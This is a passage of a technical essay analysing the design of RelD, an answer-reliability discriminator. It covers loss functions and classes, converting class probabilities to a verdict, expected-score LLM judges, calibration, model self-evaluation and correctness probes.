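Suppose an answer's true score is 0.85, in the middle of class 9. Two networks each give class 9 a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on the adjacent class 10, and the other puts it on class 1, at the far end of the scale.

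| | Rest on class 10 | Rest on class 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, −ln 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the class midpoints | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Squared error of that mean | 0.0016 | 0.1024 |

The cross-entropy is the same, but the squared errors differ by a factor of 64. This difference can also change RelD's verdict. If the second network moved another 0.04 of probability from class 9 to class 1, its mean would drop just below 0.5 and RelD would reject a good answer, even though the cross-entropy would rise only from 0.51 to 0.58.

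Shoghi, Shoghi and colleagues (2024) call this problem "histogram distance bias" in *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression*. To reduce it, they add a second term to the loss, the absolute difference between the true value and the mean of the predicted distribution. In the example, that term would be 0.04 for the first network and 0.32 for the second. They tested the change on predicting the energies of molecules on catalyst surfaces. On test data similar to the training data, it lowered the average error by 1.5% to 4%, depending on the network, which is a modest gain given how serious the problem looks in the example.

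The handicap of ignoring the order of the classes is modest because cross-entropy accounts for distance indirectly, over many examples. A network minimizes its expected cross-entropy by giving each class a probability equal to its actual frequency. If answers of a certain kind fall into class 9 six times in ten and into class 10 otherwise, a network that assigns the remaining probability to class 1 instead of class 10 incurs a large loss each time class 10 occurs. But the network learns nothing about class 8 or 10 from an example of class 9, so it has to learn each class from that class's own examples. RelQA has more than 100,000 answers per class on average, which should make this less of a handicap than in a small dataset.

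### Spreading the target over neighboring classes

The histogram loss restores some of the order among the classes. It draws a bell curve around the true score and gives each class the area under the curve within its range, instead of putting the whole target on one class. Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed it in 2018, and Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) studied why it works in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*. They call the bell-curve version HL-Gauss and the one-class version, which is RelD's loss, HL-OneBin.

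For a score of 0.85 and ten classes, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.075 gives class 9 a target of about 0.51, classes 8 and 10 about 0.24 each, and class 7 about 0.02. Suppose a network puts 0.6 on class 9, 0.32 on one other class and 0.01 on each of the rest. The small values are there because the loss uses the logarithm of each predicted probability, so a zero can make it infinite. If the 0.32 is on class 10, the loss is 1.72. If it is on class 1, the loss is 2.53, so HL-Gauss penalizes the distant error more than the near one. But the loss is also 2.53 if the 0.32 is on class 5, which is much closer to the truth than class 1. The bell curve gives almost no probability to classes beyond the nearest ones, which is why Shoghi and colleagues conclude that it only partly solves the problem.

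Imani and colleagues compared the losses on four ordinary regression datasets. The differences were clearest on the dataset where the network estimates the position of a CT scan slice along the body. Average test error was 0.098 with HL-Gauss, 0.176 with squared error, and 0.335 with HL-OneBin. HL-OneBin's error was therefore nearly twice that of squared error, the loss that Chen and colleagues gave up.

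Most of HL-OneBin's error there came from rounding. Imani and colleagues tested another variant that divides each target between the two nearest classes so that the mean is exact. For example, a score of 0.87 becomes a weight of 0.8 on class 9 and 0.2 on class 10. That variant had an error of 0.103, almost as low as HL-Gauss's. On a second dataset, where the network predicts a song's release year, rounding hardly mattered, and HL-OneBin and HL-Gauss had nearly equal errors of 5.906 and 5.903.

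RelD's case is probably closer to the songs. If scores are evenly spread within each class, replacing them with the midpoint of a class 0.1 wide introduces an average error of 0.025. RelD only has to decide whether a score is above or below 0.5, which is the boundary between classes 5 and 6, so rounding a label to the middle of its class never moves it across 0.5. With an odd number of classes, such as nine, 0.5 would fall in the middle of a class, and that class would mix reliable and unreliable answers.

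### Why classification might still fit better

Not all of the proposed explanations for the success of classification apply to RelD. One is that regression has trouble with targets that vary widely in scale. *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (Khakhar and Buckman, 2022) gives the example of predicting the half-lives of isotopes, which range over more than 50 orders of magnitude. Squared error there depends almost entirely on the longest half-lives, so a network could predict zero for all the short ones with little effect on the error. RelD's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so this can't be what went wrong.

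Chen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is more stable than squared error when some values are much more common than others. RelQA's two tags are nearly balanced, but the ten classes must be less even. Averaged over the nine datasets, 18% of final scores are in the lowest third of the scale, 54% in the middle third and 28% in the highest, so the lowest classes are probably rare. But ordinary cross-entropy gives rare classes no extra weight, and a network trained with it also learns to favor the common ones. There is therefore little reason to think that imbalance explains RelD's improvement.

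Targets with two peaks are a better candidate, although RelQA's scores don't pile up at the two ends. RelD's input doesn't include the reference answer, so for an answer such as "1988", a high score and a low score may both be plausible while one in between is unlikely. If 0.85 and 0.25 are equally likely, squared error pushes the output toward 0.55, a score that such answers almost never get. Ten class probabilities can express both possibilities. But in all nine RelQA datasets, the middle third of the score range holds at least as many answers as at least one of the outer thirds. Some of the metrics in the final score are high even for wrong answers, which pulls the peaks together.

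Imani and colleagues also found direct evidence that the benefit does not come from describing the full distribution. They tried a mixture density network, which predicts a blend of several bell curves and so can represent two peaks. On the CT data its error was 0.153, only slightly better than with squared error. They also had a network predict the distribution as a side task while it learned the score by squared error, and this did not improve results substantially. RelD, in any case, reduces its class probabilities to one number, which discards most of the extra description.

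The remaining possible explanation is that classification is easier to train. In the experiments of Imani and colleagues, HL-Gauss reduced the training error much faster than squared error did, and its gradients (the corrections to the network's weights) varied less. To separate this effect from the quality of the features the network learns, they fixed all the layers except the last at random values and trained only the last one. The average test error was 2.7 with HL-Gauss and 9.3 with squared error, although both networks had the same untrained features. HL-OneBin trained about as smoothly as HL-Gauss, so RelD's loss could have the same benefit.

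Their mathematical argument is less convincing for RelD. They show that the size of the gradient is limited by |ŝ − S| for squared error and by Σ|tᵢ − pᵢ| for the histogram loss, where tᵢ is the target probability of class i, with both multiplied by the same factor. The limit for squared error can be very large if the network's output is far from the target, while the sum over classes can never exceed 2. But when scores are between 0 and 1, a network that outputs roughly sensible values has small errors anyway. In the worked example with class 9, the sum is 0.8 for both predictions, while the errors are only 0.04 and 0.32. Any advantage would have to come from early training or from steadier gradients, rather than smaller ones.

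Label noise may also matter. When Imani and colleagues replaced some training targets with random values, both histogram losses were more robust than squared error, and absolute error was more robust still. If noise caused the problem with Chen and colleagues' regression, switching from squared to absolute error might have fixed it without using classes. But many of RelQA's wrong labels err in a consistent direction, and no choice of loss can correct that.

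### Evidence from games and from tables

The best-known case for replacing regression with classification comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) studied value functions, networks that predict how much more reward a program can expect from its current position. They replaced squared error with the classification loss HL-Gauss and got better results in Atari games, Wordle, chess and robot control, where peak performance was 67% higher.

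To find out which part of the change mattered, they kept the softmax outputs but trained them with squared error. This brought no gain on Atari games, so the cross-entropy was essential there. On the CT data, however, Imani and colleagues found that softmax outputs with a squared error on their mean lowered the error from 0.176 to 0.122, more than half of the improvement that HL-Gauss achieved. Either component can evidently matter, depending on the task, and Chen and colleagues changed both.

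Much of the gain in games came from handling difficulties that RelD doesn't have. A value function learns from targets that keep changing because they depend on the program's own changing predictions and decisions. When Farebrother and colleagues had the network evaluate a fixed way of playing, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they removed the random element from the Atari games. RelD's labels stay fixed throughout training, although they are noisy.

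The closest parallel is chess, where the researchers trained networks to imitate the position scores of Stockfish, a strong chess program, so the targets were fixed, as RelD's are. Earlier work on the same task had found that putting each target on a single class beat squared error, and Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss did better again. They call the single-class target "lossy" because of the rounding. These results support Chen and colleagues' decision to switch to classes, but also suggest that HL-Gauss would have worked better than single-class targets.

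*Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares 18 ways of training a network to predict a number on 41 tabular datasets, tuning each method separately for each dataset with up to 100 trials. Most of the 18 didn't consistently beat squared error, but three stood out. HL-Gauss and a similar method both spread the target over neighboring classes, while quantile loss trains the network to predict many percentiles of the target and then averages them. The single-class method that RelD uses was also tested but was not among the three.

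The researchers then tried HL-Gauss and quantile loss on three more advanced networks. The table shows the median reduction in error compared with squared error, and how many of the 41 datasets each method won and lost (the rest were ties):

| Network | HL-Gauss, reduction | Quantile loss, reduction | HL-Gauss, record | Quantile loss, record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple network (MLP) | 0.65% | 0.55% | 19 won, 5 lost | 21 won, 5 lost |
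| TabM | 0.54% | 0.58% | 17 won, 5 lost | 20 won, 5 lost |
| RealMLP | 0.12% | 0.40% | 13 won, 11 lost | 20 won, 5 lost |
| TabPack | 0.06% | 0.46% | 8 won, 13 lost | 18 won, 2 lost |

All of these gains are below 1%, and on TabPack, HL-Gauss did worse more often than it did better. Keeping squared error but switching to Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), reduced the median error by 1.5%, compared with 0.78% for switching to HL-Gauss under the old optimizer.

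These networks learned from tables and most were small, so the percentages don't carry over to a pre-trained text encoder, but they do show how well squared error can work when tuned carefully. If regression did perform poorly on RelQA, then probably either Chen and colleagues tuned it less carefully than the version they kept, or fine-tuning ELECTRA makes squared error unusually hard to optimize. Their paper doesn't report the results needed to tell which.

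### Four, six, eight or ten classes

After switching to classification, Chen and colleagues tested four, six, eight and ten classes. They report that agreement with human ratings improved as the number of classes grew. The results appear only as a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They chose ten classes, like the weights of the metrics, for agreement with human ratings, which may inflate RelD's reported agreement.

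It makes sense that ten classes would work better than four. With four classes, answers scoring 0.51 and 0.74 have the same label, so the network can't learn from the labels that one is better. With ten, they are two classes apart. The AUC depends on how all the answers are ranked, including those far from the threshold, so the extra detail helps even though the final verdict is only yes or no.

Chen and colleagues dropped regression because it did poorly, yet found that classification did best with the most classes, which they describe as bringing it closer to regression. These findings are compatible because the fineness of the labels is separate from the method of learning them. Going from four classes to ten makes the labels finer but keeps the softmax outputs and the cross-entropy loss. The failed regression had the finest labels of all, but a different output and a different loss. Together,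 the two results suggest that fine labels help and that something else about the regression made it do poorly.

Adding more and more classes wouldn't lead back to squared error either. If each class has width w, the cross-entropy can be written as

−log p_c = −log(p_c / w) − log w.

The last term is a constant, and p_c / w is the height of the predicted histogram at the true score. As the classes become narrower, training therefore maximizes the probability density at the true score and leaves the shape of the distribution free. Squared error amounts to the same thing with the shape prescribed. For a bell curve centered on ŝ with a fixed standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of the density is

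(ŝ − S)² / (2σ²) + constant,

so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the squared error. Classification with very many classes is thus a kind of regression, but one in which the network can predict any distribution instead of only the center of a fixed bell curve.

Chen and colleagues also saw a tension between the ten-class model's agreement with people, which was the best of those tested, and their worry that even five grades, from "not reliable" to "highly reliable", might go beyond most people's intuitive sense of reliability. But the volunteers never saw the classes. They marked each answer 0 or 1, and the ten classes were internal to the network. The number of grades a person can tell apart matters for what an interface displays, but has little to do with how finely to label the training data.

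Ten was the largest number of classes they tried, so the best number may be higher. Imani and colleagues found that HL-Gauss performs worse with too few classes and that its results barely change above 30. Rudenko and colleagues considered between 32 and 1,024 classes. RelQA is large enough for more classes, since even 100 would average about 14,000 answers each. But the single-class target would probably need replacing. With 100 classes, it could treat a prediction of 0.86 for a score of 0.85 as just as wrong as a prediction of 0.05. In the CT experiments, HL-OneBin was the only version for which one measure of test error rose with the number of classes.

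## Turning ten class probabilities into one verdict

Chen and colleagues had to reduce RelD's ten class probabilities to a single number. They wanted a yes-or-no verdict because they expected most people to think of an answer as reliable or unreliable rather than rate it on a ten-point scale.

### Do people judge in two categories?

Chen and colleagues didn't test this assumption, and their data gives it little support. Their rule-based "human metric" leaves at least two thirds of the answers in every dataset ambiguous, though much of that is because the rule requires a match with the reference. Their volunteers rated answers 0 or 1, but they had no other option. When the volunteers disagreed too much about an answer, the researchers discarded it and drew another, so the remaining ratings are probably more clear-cut than people's views of ordinary answers would be.

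People can also use finer scales. A five-point scale hadn't separated chatbot answers well enough for Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), so in *ALMA* they asked annotators to rate the answers from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding"), with a written definition for every grade. People don't always agree even when there are only two options. MT-Bench is a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, report that the raters were unanimous on 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons, or 62%. But those raters were judging which answer was better, and people may well agree more often on whether a date is right.

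A better argument for two categories is that a program must either show an answer or withhold it. This supports making the final verdict binary, but not discarding the finer information before then.

### The three conversions

Chen and colleagues considered three ways to turn the ten classes into a verdict. One, which they call normalization, converts the final score directly to 0 or 1. Their short description could mean either that they trained a network on the two final tags or that they rounded the ten-class prediction, turning classes 1 to 5 into 0 and classes 6 to 10 into 1. They acknowledge that the conversion loses information, because 0.51 and 0.95 both become 1.

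The "discrete values" method takes the highest class probability, max pᵢ, as the final value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that this value doesn't show which class it belongs to.

The third method, which RelD uses, is a weighted average. Each class i gets a weight wᵢ, and the final value is

p' = (Σ wᵢpᵢ − w_min) / (w_max − w_min),

where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights. Subtracting and dividing puts the result between 0 and 1. RelD classifies the answer as reliable if p' is above 0.5.

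Chen and colleagues don't report the weights, but the obvious choice is to number the classes in order. Suppose there are four classes, weighted 1 to 4, and the network gives the lowest class a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The weighted sum is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6, so p' = (1.6 − 1) / 3 = 0.2. If the probabilities are reversed to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), the sum is 3.4 and p' is 0.8.

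| Class probabilities | Normalization (by rounding) | Highest probability | Weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The highest-probability rule gives the worst and best answers the same score, 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass both. The rule measures how confident the network is in its top class, regardless of which class that is. Normalization separates the two answers, but only the weighted average also allows scores in between.

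An easy fix for the highest-probability rule would be to use the grade of the most likely class (the mode) instead of its probability, since the network's output already identifies that class. Chen and colleagues don't mention testing this version, which would have been a stronger alternative to compare with the weighted average.

The missing weights matter less than one might think. Weights of 1 to 4, 0 to 3 or 10, 20, 30 and 40 all give the same p', because the formula removes the starting point and the scale. Only unequal spacing would change the result. With ten equally spaced classes, p' is the expected final score, slightly stretched. If m is the mean of the class midpoints, which run from 0.05 to 0.95, then

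p' = (m − 0.05) / 0.9.

An m of 0.5 gives a p' of 0.5, so the stretching never changes a verdict.

### What the comparison found

Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on the answers of all five generators and charted the results. Normalization agreed with the final tags slightly better than the weighted average did, but the weighted average agreed with the volunteers' ratings significantly better than both other methods, for every generator. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the weighted average, just as they selected RelD's metric weights and number of classes for agreement with human ratings.

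It makes sense that normalization matched the tags better, since it aims directly at them. The weighted average aims at the expected score, and the two can point in opposite directions. To match the tags as often as possible, one should add up the probabilities of classes 6 to 10, which gives the network's probability that the tag is "reliable". The following three invented cases show how far that sum can differ from p':

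| Class probabilities | p' | Probability of a "reliable" tag |
|---|---:|---:|
| All on class 8 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 on class 6, 0.4 on class 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 on class 5, 0.4 on class 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

In the second case, RelD would reject an answer whose tag is more likely to be "reliable", and in the third it would do the reverse. Such lopsided outputs are probably uncommon, which would explain why normalization had only a small advantage.

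The result against human ratings could mean that the tags predict human judgment less well than the scores behind them. An answer that scores 0.51 gets the same tag as one that scores 0.95, but people are presumably more likely to accept the second. If this explanation is right, accuracy against the tags is a poor way to choose between methods.

However, the weighted average could have won by a wide margin without producing any better verdicts, because of how agreement was measured. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the tags by accuracy and agreement with people by AUC. If normalization outputs only 0 and 1, all answers with the same verdict tie, which affects the AUC but not the accuracy. Suppose a method gives the correct verdict on 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. With outputs of 0 and 1, its AUC is exactly 0.85. If the same verdicts came from applying a threshold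 to a continuous score, normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, the AUC would be about 0.93.

Both explanations may be partly right. The paper could have distinguished between them by reporting the AUC against the tags and the accuracy against the human ratings, but it reports neither.

### Expected scores in LLM judges

Researchers face the same choice when an LLM judge grades answers, for example from 1 to 5. Before writing a grade, the model assigns a probability to every possible one. The usual practice is to keep the grade that the model writes, which is typically the most likely one. The alternative is to compute the expected value,

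ŷ = Σ y · p(y | x),

where x is the judge's input and the sum runs over the possible grades y. This is RelD's weighted average without the rescaling, with the grades as weights. As *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, taking the most likely grade maps many different distributions to the same number, and the expected value preserves more of the difference.

In December 2024, *ALMA* reported an early large gain from using the expected value as the score. Yasunaga and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 4,000 graded answers and used it to choose the best of 200 answers to each prompt. Whole-number grades were too coarse for this because several answers would get a 9, whereas with the expected value an answer could score 9.21. Using the expected value raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, from 66.9% to 84.6% without further training.

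Wang and colleagues then tested the idea more widely, on four judge models and several ways of asking for a judgment. The expected value was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B graded answers from 1 to 9, the most likely grades tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs. A tie counted as half correct, but the expected values picked the better answer in 69% of those cases. Breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 points of the expected value's lead of 7.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o, it accounts for 3.7 of 4.0 points.

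This supports the less interesting explanation of RelD's result. Breaking ties improves a ranking, and therefore the AUC, but it helps much less when a discriminator only compares one answer with a fixed threshold.

The expected value also helps only if the model spreads its probability over several grades. Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to write out its reasoning first narrowed the distribution, so the expected value and the most likely grade were nearly the same. Leaving out the reasoning improved RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points on average with the expected value, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely grade.

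More recently, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from tests of small judge models with five grading scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100. In most of the valid runs, expected scores agreed with human ratings better than the most likely grades did. No scale was best overall, and each of the five came first for at least one combination of dataset and model. RelD's ten classes may also suit its own data without being a good general choice.

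### Training on the expected score

RelD's network learns its class probabilities with cross-entropy and averages them only afterwards. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, put the average into the training itself. Their method, RAFT, minimizes

L = (y* − Σ y · p(y | x))²,

where y* is the correct grade. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss takes the order of the grades into account. The method keeps the separate probabilities of a classifier but returns to the squared error that Chen and colleagues had dropped.

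Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended RAFT to judges that write an explanation before the grade. They added a cross-entropy term for the explanation and the grade, and trained the final model on explanations that an earlier version of it had written. Their experiments separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the training loss. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with the reference grades on four benchmarks, with Mistral-7B as the judge and the model's own explanations as training data:

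| Training loss | How the grade is obtained | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Cross-entropy | The grade the model writes | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Expected value | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy plus RAFT loss (TRACT) | Expected value | 0.650 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from the scoring rule and the rest from the loss. For comparison, ordinary training on GPT-4's explanations reached 0.557, and RAFT without explanations reached 0.623.

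*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains from changing the scoring rule alone. Switching to the expected value raised the average correlation from 0.591 to 0.607 for Prometheus-2, a model trained as a judge, and from 0.436 to 0.437 for an untuned Qwen3-8B. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, fell slightly for both. Chiang and colleagues may have found larger gains because their baseline was the written grade, which they describe as a sample from the model's distribution. A sampled grade is noisier than the most likely one, so averaging can improve on it more.

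REAL's main contribution is training the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several explanations for the same answer, and training reinforces those that lead to an expected grade closer to the correct one. If the correct grade is 5, two explanations can both lead to that grade but have expected values of 4.99 and 4.70. A right-or-wrong reward treats them equally, while REAL favors the first. Starting from the TRACT model, REAL raised the average correlation for Mistral-7B from 0.632 to 0.679, compared with 0.641 for a right-or-wrong reward. For Qwen3-32B, REAL reached 0.710, compared with 0.626 for RAFT.

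Mistral improved only on the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.939 to 0.932. Cross-entropy was still useful, because REAL reached only 0.660 without a term that rewards a high probability for the correct grade.

These results support RelD's weighted average, and suggest that Chen and colleagues could have improved RelD by using the average in training too. But the judges in these studies graded general quality, and the studies often compared their grades with GPT-4's. Matching such grades more closely doesn't necessarily make a judge better at detecting false statements.

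### Is p' a probability of being right?

The value p' is a rescaled expected quality score, although Chen and colleagues call it a "probability value". It looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1 and they use 0.5 as the threshold. A p' of 0.8 means that the network predicts an expected final score of about 0.77, not that the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

The difference is large when the final score is misleading. The simplified mix of metrics used earlier gave the wrong answer "Apollo 12 landed on the moon in 1969" a score of 0.84 and the right answer "Apollo 11" a score of 0.33. A network that predicted both answers' classes with certainty would give the wrong answer a p' of 0.89 and the right one 0.33. These values would be perfect predictions of the final score but very poor estimates of the probability that each answer is right.

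The value p' also differs from the probability of a "reliable" tag. An answer with all its probability on class 8 is certain to be tagged "reliable", yet its p' is 0.78. The RelD paper leaves some doubt about this, because one sentence mentions using cross-entropy "for approximation" together with the 0.5 threshold. If Chen and colleagues also used that loss to train p' itself to match the tags, p' would be closer to the probability of the tag, but it would still not be the probability that the answer is true.

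The average also doesn't show how uncertain the network is. p' is 0.5 whether the network splits its probability evenly between classes 1 and 10 or between classes 5 and 6. In the first case, the answer is probably either very good or very bad, and looking it up would show which. In the second, the network predicts a mediocre score with some confidence.

A score can do well on AUC or Pearson correlation without matching the true probability. *Tackling prediction tasks in relational databases with LLMs* (2024) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the true probability is optimal for AUC. Squaring every score, for instance, would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and leave the AUC unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for Pearson correlation, which stays the same if one multiplies all the scores by a positive number or adds a constant. RelD's AUC of about 0.85 against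 human ratings therefore shows that p' ranks answers fairly well, but not that its values match how often answers are reliable.

To get a probability from p', one has to calibrate it on answers that people have graded. Suppose they grade 1,000 answers with a p' close to 0.8 and find 640 of them right. New answers with that score should then get a probability of 0.64. Instead of doing this separately for each range of scores, one can fit a curve such as

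P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·p' + b))),

choosing a and b to fit the grades. If a is positive, the curve keeps the order of the answers, so it doesn't change the AUC.

For p' to be the probability that an answer is right, it has to be calibrated against grades that measure correctness. Calibrating it against the final tags would produce the probability of the tag, including all its labeling errors. Calibrating it against human quality scores wouldn't produce a probability of being right either. Liu, James and colleagues combined six judges and got final scores much closer to human scores than those from single judges or simpler combinations, with an average calibration error of 0.059 compared with 0.179 or more. They point out that this doesn't show the judges' probabilities for individual grades are calibrated.

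Chen and colleagues report no calibration, although they had human ratings for 9,000 answers, more than enough to fit a two-parameter curve. Those ratings would have been an imperfect basis for calibration, because the researchers had replaced the answers that people disagreed about. A curve fitted to the remaining answers could make p' look more decisive than it is on the disputed ones.

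## Models that rate their own answers and models that rate others' answers

RelD is a separate network trained on 1.4 million graded answers. Asking the generator whether its own answer is right takes fewer resources, but it helps only if the model can detect an error it has just made.

### Asking the generator about its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters that rate their own answers. Their measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when a second prompt asks whether its answer is true or false. That prompt doesn't show who wrote the answer, so it looks the same whether the model is rating its own answer or someone else's.

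The tests covered trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, math word problems and short computer programs. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor, and P(True) was usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

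Showing the model several of its own answers helped more. The researchers drew five answers to each question, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model to rate one of them. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the five ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. When the model rates "James Monroe", the repeated "Jefferson" is a hint that Monroe is wrong. The model rated short answers significantly better this way, but the method helped less with programs and worked math solutions, where two right answers rarely look alike. Chen and colleagues discarded similar information when they kept only the majority answers for RelQA.

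The researchers also found that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. They had models of each size rate answers from models of every size, and the answers of smaller models were always easier to classify. One explanation is that a model's wrong answers are, almost by definition, answers it gave a high probability. But smaller models may also make cruder mistakes that any rater would catch, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Larger models were consistently better raters, even of their own answers.

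P(True) takes an extra pass through the model, so it should beat the scores that come free with the answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The free score in the table below comes from the average log-probability of the chosen option's tokens. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the numbers are AUCs:

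| Test | Model | Free score | P(True) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |

On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-ratings were worse than guessing. The wrong options there are popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may well choose it and then rate it as correct. Prompt wording also mattered. Qwen-1.5B's self-rating had an AUC of 0.548 with one prompt and 0.620 with another, compared with 0.611 for the score based on average log-probability. On TruthfulQA, a score based on the sum of the log-probabilities often worked better than one based on the average. The large gain on ARC-Challenge partly reflects a weak baseline, which was barely better than chance.

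### Predicting whether the generator knows the answer

P(True) requires a finished answer, but the Anthropic researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They added a small output layer, called a head, and fine-tuned the whole model with it. To get labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "know" and 10 labeled "don't know". Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the head outputs the share of right answers, here 2/3, so the head learns a continuous score from yes-or-no labels. RelD's final tags instead turn a continuous score into a yes or no.

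On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated the questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest with an AUC of 0.864. It did worse on some kinds of task that were missing from its training.

P(IK) can't replace a discriminator, because it gives every answer to a question the same score. If a generator gets a question right 20 times out of 30, its 10 wrong answers have the same P(IK) as its 20 right ones. P(IK) is useful earlier, because a program can check it before the generator writes anything and search for a source instead if the score is low.

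It also measures success, which can differ from knowledge. Owain Evans gave the researchers the example of asking for a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random is right about three times in four.

### High ratings for doubtful answers in RelQA

RelQA's answers also come with ratings by language models. Chen and colleagues describe these ratings as inspired by self-evaluation, but they don't say whether each generator rated its own answers or one model rated them all. The ratings therefore show how language models grade answers, without isolating self-rating. The table compares the share of answers in the top third of the scales for goodness and for similarity to the reference with the share that the final tag calls reliable:

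| Dataset | High goodness | High similarity | Reliable by final tag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | 99.5% | 63.8% | 78.6% |
| CoQA | 95.6% | 74.1% | 45.8% |
| NewsQA | 98.4% | 52.9% | 33.2% |
| QuAC | 82.7% | 21.4% | 16.4% |

On QuAC, 82.7% of answers got a high goodness rating, but only 16.4% received a final tag of "reliable", so at least 66% had both a high rating and an "unreliable" tag. A discriminator that accepted every highly rated answer would match the final tag on at most 34% of answers, while one that rejected every answer would match it on 84%. The goodness rating is also part of the final score, which should have made the rating and the tag agree more often.

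Some of this gap exists because the tag penalizes correct answers with unusual wording. The similarity ratings give a rough estimate of this effect. On NewsQA, 53% of the answers were rated highly similar to the reference but only 33% passed, so the tag probably rejects many good answers there. On QuAC, the figures are closer, at 21% and 16%, but the tag may still be too strict because a conversational question can have several correct answers and the reference contains only one.

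"Goodness" is also vague, because a clear, relevant answer with a wrong date might deserve a 4 for general quality. Even so, a rating that is high for 83% of answers on the hardest dataset and for at least 92% on all the others can't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

### What probes on a generator's activations detect

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), instead of asking the generator for a rating. Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, as in the OpenHalDet benchmark. But a generator usually rates its right answers as correct and some of its wrong ones as incorrect, so a probe could get a good AUC by detecting whether the generator would rate an answer as correct, without any further information about whether the answer is right.

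Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated these possibilities. Four models answered math problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. This sorts the answers into four groups, shown here with invented counts:

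| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer is right | 45 | 5 |
| Answer is wrong | 15 | 35 |

A probe that detects correctness should score rejected right answers above endorsed wrong ones, and a probe that detects endorsement should do the opposite. Comparing endorsed right answers with rejected wrong ones can't distinguish the two probes, because both should score the endorsed right answers higher.

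Lu's simplest probe took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and scored each new answer by how far its activations lay in that direction. Although this probe had no information about endorsement, it tended to score endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. The AUC for that ranking ranged from 0.567 to 0.874 across all eight tests, each of which trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the other.

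Lu also split the average difference into two parts. If μ is the average activation of a group, with R and W for right and wrong answers and e and r for endorsed and rejected ones, the two directions are

endorsement = ½[(μ_Re − μ_Rr) + (μ_We − μ_Wr)],

correctness = ½[(μ_Re − μ_We) + (μ_Rr − μ_Wr)].

On new questions from the same subject, the endorsement direction predicted the model's verdict on the conflicting answers in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUCs of 0.649 to 0.915. The correctness direction predicted the correctness of those answers in only one combination, Llama-3.1-8B on math.

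A probe can be useful even if it tracks whether the model endorses an answer rather than whether the answer is right. With the invented counts above, a probe that copied the model's verdict would have an AUC of 0.80 over all 100 answers, in the middle of the range usually published for such methods. But it would rank every right answer the model rejected below every wrong answer it endorsed. A good overall AUC therefore doesn't show that a probe can detect a generator's high-confidence errors.

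The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Lu kept only answers that the model itself judged fairly confidently, and the conflicting answers are by definition the ones it judged wrongly. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and probes more flexible than an average difference might extract more information about correctness.

### Is judging easier than answering?

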